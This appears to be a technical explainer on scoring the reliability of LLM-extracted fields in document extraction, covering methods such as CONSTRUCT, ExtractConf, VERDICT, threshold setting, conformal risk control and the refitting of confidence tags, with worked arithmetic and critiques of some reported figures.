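Shared errors limit what voting can do. Suppose three models each get 90% of doses right and their errors are independent. Even if wrong models always gave the same wrong dose, the majority would be wrong only 2.8% of the time:

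$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

If the three models' errors were independent, all three would agree on a wrong dose in one record out of 1,000. But if each model is still right 90% of the time and 6% of the reports have a confusing table that leads all three to the same wrong dose, the majority is wrong about 6.5% of the time. Adding more models of the same kind can't bring that below 6%. The effect is largest for unanimous answers, where the share that are wrong rises from about 0.14% with independent errors to 6.8% with the confusing tables.

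### Five reviews of one record

*Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* describes CONSTRUCT, a system that relies entirely on a second model's review. It needs no labelled data or token probabilities, which GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro didn't expose at the time of testing. The reviewing model receives the original prompt, the document and the finished record, and answers five differently worded requests in parallel.

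CONSTRUCT sends the model three types of request and averages each field's scores across them. In the first, the model gives one score for the whole record, which tends to miss mistakes in individual fields. In the second, it scores every field, which makes it look at each one but divides its attention. In the third, it lists doubtful fields and then scores the record, and CONSTRUCT gives the listed fields 0.1 and the others 0.9.

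For the whole record, CONSTRUCT also converts field scores into a record score with a harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} 1/S_i}$$

If five fields score 0.95 and one scores 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.80 but the harmonic mean is 0.24. The low result is appropriate because one wrong field makes the record wrong. CONSTRUCT then averages the harmonic mean with the scores the model gave the whole record.

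The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini to review records from five models on four datasets. In every case, CONSTRUCT ranked whole records better than a single review or average token probability did. It also ranked fields better than a separate review of each field did, and it cost less. A cheap model can therefore help find errors in a stronger model's output. The researchers work for Cleanlab, which sells such scores, and they wrote or revised all four datasets themselves, so an independent test would be useful.

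One example of CONSTRUCT's scoring shows why a team should keep the field scores. A caller reported that a customer had slipped in a shop, and the model invented an insured object with the identifier "OBJ-000001". CONSTRUCT gave that field 0.25 but the whole record 0.64, so a team that accepted every record scoring above 0.5 would have accepted the invented object. CONSTRUCT's scores are meant to rank records, not to estimate probabilities, so 0.64 doesn't mean the record has a 64% chance of being right.

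### Two ways of reading an invoice

ExtractConf, which Kumar (2026) describes in *Beyond Logprobs*, has GPT-4o read each document twice with different instructions. In the "Hunter" call, GPT-4o is told to find the value of a particular field, which pressures the model to produce one even when the field is absent. In the "Mapper" call, it is told to list the values the document contains, so it invents less but overlooks values that don't stand out. If Hunter returns a purchase-order number and Mapper finds none, the number may be invented, which repeating the Hunter call five times wouldn't reveal.

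A classifier combines 40 measurements from the two calls and the page, including token probabilities, whether the two values match, how far apart on the page the calls found them, and how sharp the image is there. Others come from optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns a page image into text and rates the legibility of each word. Kumar trained the classifier on 1,072 labelled fields from real invoices and tested it on 267 others. GPT-4o had got about 73% of the test fields right.

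| Evidence | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.692 |
| Average token probability | 0.705 |
| Agreement between five runs | 0.744 |
| Classifier with token probabilities | 0.880 |
| Classifier with OCR | 0.896 |
| Classifier with everything except Mapper | 0.911 |
| Classifier with everything | 0.928 |

The biggest gain came from training on labelled fields. A simple average of token probabilities scored 0.705, while a classifier that also used the type of field scored 0.880. The Mapper call, the new idea, added only 0.017, which could be chance because the test had about 71 wrong fields. The strong result for OCR makes sense, because an unreadable page causes errors that may not show up in the model's uncertainty.

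Kumar also reports 99.1% accuracy when the system accepts 80% of fields, which can't be right. If 73% of all fields are correct, even a perfect ranking would make at most about 92% of the accepted fields correct. The accuracy figure is therefore not a sound basis for planning staffing, but the AUROC values don't depend on it.

### Separate scores for a value and its location

*VERDICT* (Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues, 2026) computes one score for each extracted value and another for its location on the page, because a program can extract the right dose but point to the wrong place, or find the right place but misread the dose. Gemini 3 Flash extracts the values. Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, then receives the page image and the values and draws a box around each one.

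A small neural network computes both scores. Its inputs are the token probabilities of the box's coordinates, the open model's activations, image features from inside the box, and an OCR check of whether the words in the box match the value. Its training set contains 75,469 fields from invoices and other business documents.

On similar documents, with the open model fine-tuned to find values, the value score had an AUROC of 0.940 and the location score had an AUROC of 0.867. Gemini got only 60% of the values right, but a threshold of 0.90 accepted 45% of the fields, and 94.5% of those were right. On shareholder notices, which were absent from the training data, the value score's AUROC fell to 0.611. The same threshold accepted 34% of the fields, and 82% of those were right, not much better than the 77% for all fields.

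Activations were among the most useful inputs on familiar documents, but they made the location score worse on new ones. They still contained information about whether a location was right, but the pattern that indicated a right answer had changed. A simple classifier fitted to activations with labels from the shareholder notices reached an AUROC of 0.911, while one fitted to the original documents scored 0.493. OCR matching transferred better to the new documents, and a system that located values by OCR alone was competitive on these printed forms.

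Labelling about 120 fields from the new documents raised the location score's AUROC from 0.641 to 0.905 on the shareholder notices and from 0.675 to 0.829 on a set of registration forms. Many teams could label that many fields, but they would first have to notice that the documents had changed.

Harikrishnan and colleagues also give an example of a misleading AUROC. Before fine-tuning, the open model found the right place for only 2% of the fields on the shareholder notices, yet the location score had an AUROC of 0.980. The network could rank well by scoring almost every field low, but it accepted only 1% of them.

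### From a score to a threshold

A team that only wants to order its review queue can sort records by score and start with the lowest. To leave high-scoring records unread, the team needs to know how many errors to expect above a given score. It can estimate this with a golden set, whether the score is computed or stated by the model.

The developer fits a curve from score to accuracy on checked records. A common method is isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls as the score rises. For ExtractConf, it cut ECE from 0.199 to 0.034 and left the ranking almost unchanged. The developer then chooses a threshold and tests it on records not used to fit the curve.

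Suppose the trial program has scores for 500 checked doses, and the team will tolerate errors in 5% of the doses it accepts without review:

| Score | Doses | Wrong | Error rate at or above the band's lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 200 | 4 | 2.0% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 150 | 9 | 3.7% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 100 | 20 | 7.3% |
| Below 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 11.6% |

A threshold of 0.7 accepts 350 doses with 13 errors, which seems to meet the target. But if the true error rate above 0.7 were 5%, a sample of this size would contain 13 or fewer errors about 16% of the time. For a threshold of 0.9, that probability is 2.6%. A team that wants 90% confidence should therefore choose 0.9, which accepts 40% of the doses instead of 70%.

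Shrestha and Kim chose the lowest threshold that kept errors to 10% in one half of their X-ray data, without allowing for sampling error. The accepted items then contained 12.4% errors for GPT-4.1 and 13.0% for Llama 4 Maverick. Their drug-label results also show that using a single threshold for everything is risky. Only 2.3% of all extractions were wrong, so a 5% target allowed the program to accept them all, including those from the sections on use in children, where about a quarter were wrong.

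Learned scores also need their acceptance thresholds fitted on separate documents. Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, fitted a flexible score and its threshold to the same checked fields. The error rate among accepted fields exceeded the 10% target in 95% of trials, because the score had partly memorised those fields. Fitting the two on separate documents brought the average error rate back below 10%.

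### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods use checked examples to set a score threshold with a mathematical guarantee about errors. The guarantee holds even if the score is poor, but the program then accepts fewer fields. A weak version of the guarantee keeps the error rate among accepted fields below the target on average, over many repetitions of the whole procedure. A stronger version gives, say, 90% confidence that the particular threshold the team chose meets the target. Neither version gives the probability that a particular dose is wrong.

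Both versions assume exchangeability, which means that the order of the checked and new records carries no information, as if they were cards from one shuffled deck. Fields from the same document aren't independent, so treating each field as a separate record breaks this assumption.

Gurram measured the trade-offs of the different guarantees on 13,859 fields that Claude Sonnet 5 had extracted from the text of 800 receipts. The tests used a 10% target and 40 random splits of the receipts.

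| Guarantee | Fields accepted | Errors among them | Splits above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| On average | 31.8% | 9.6% | 19 of 40 |
| 90% confidence, fields treated as independent | 17.1% | 6.8% | 1 of 40 |
| 90% confidence, corrected for clustering | 14.0% | 5.1% | 0 of 40 |
| 90% confidence, whole receipts as the unit | 6.0% | 2.0% | 0 of 40 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the top one uses a better score and the bottom one limits the average error rate per receipt. But more certainty clearly requires more human review. The guarantee whose assumptions best fit real documents left 94% of the fields for people to review, and in almost half the splits it accepted no fields.

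Part of that burden comes from the extractor. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the smallest share of records that any method must send to review. If a share *μ* of all records is wrong and the target is *α*, then

$$\text{share reviewed} \ge \frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}$$

The bound assumes a perfect score, with which only wrong records go to people. For the trial program, with 24 wrong records in 100 and a 5% target, the bound is 0.19 / 0.95, or 20%. Reviewing 20 wrong records leaves 4 errors among the other 80, which is 5%. According to the answer key, 51% of the receipt fields were wrong, so by those labels only about 54% of the fields could have been accepted even with a perfect score. In such cases, improving the extraction may save more work than improving the score.

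The guarantee no longer holds if the new records differ from the checked ones. Kotte moved thresholds from one dataset to another in 16 cases where the error rate on the new dataset was above the target, and 14 of the thresholds missed the target. The trial program would face the same risk if the developer began retrying records until their scores passed, because the golden records came from single attempts.

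### Keeping the confidence tag as one input

A developer can also fit a curve to the confidence tag, since this procedure doesn't require the score to come from outside the model. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) did this with isotonic regression and reduced the ECE of stated confidence from 0.16–0.27 to 0.005–0.032. After fitting, the tags still helped predict when a model would decline to answer, beyond what token probabilities could predict. The tags therefore contained some information that the token probabilities lacked, although predicting a refusal is different from predicting an error.

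Gurram's results on receipts show that the usefulness of tags can vary greatly between programs. Sonnet 5's tags had an AUROC of 0.845, far higher than in the OCBC and ExtractConf tests, and were the most important input to the learned score. Claude Haiku 4.5's tags reached only 0.610 on the same kind of receipts. Much of that gap arose because the models filled in different fields. On fields that both filled in, the AUROC was 0.691 for Sonnet and 0.621 for Haiku.

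Fitting a curve can't separate records that have the same tag. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, a study from the ACL 2026 conference, found that Qwen3-32B used only eight confidence values for a whole set of film reviews, and more than half of its tags were 95%. Their remedy uses the probabilities of the digits that the model could have written:

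$$\text{score} = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d \times P(\text{tens digit} = d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d \times P(\text{units digit} = d)$$

Suppose two trial records have the tag 95. In the first, the tens digit was 9 with probability 0.98 and 8 with probability 0.02. In the second, it was 9 with probability 0.70, 8 with probability 0.20 and 7 with probability 0.10. If the units digit in both was 5 with probability 0.80 and otherwise 0, the scores are 93.8 and 90.0. This breaks the tie without another call to the model.

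To reach 98% accuracy on the film reviews, the program had to set aside 39.7% of the answers with ordinary tags and 28.1% with weighted ones. Over four classification tasks, average accuracy across all possible rejection rates rose from 0.713 to 0.736. AUROC improved by only 0.009 and ECE hardly changed, so the method mainly gives a developer more thresholds to choose from. The result still needs a fitted curve, and the method works only if the supplier exposes token probabilities.

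A refitted tag adds less overhead than checkable fields when a team already has a golden set and processes many similar documents with the same model and prompt. The tag adds a few tokens per record, while quotations add text to every field and need code to check them. It also suits judgements that no single passage can settle, such as whether a review is favourable. For a dose, a quotation is usually better because it works from the first record without any labels and gives the reviewer a passage to look up.

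The fitted curve stops being valid when the model, prompt or type of document changes, or when a reviewer challenges the answer. Rare fields may have too few checked examples to fit a curve.

A learned score can also combine the tag with the result of a check, such as whether the program could find the value on the receipt. In Gurram's data, values that the program could find were right 35 percentage points more often than values it couldn't. To see whether the tag adds anything, the developer can fit the score with and without it and compare the two versions on held-out documents.
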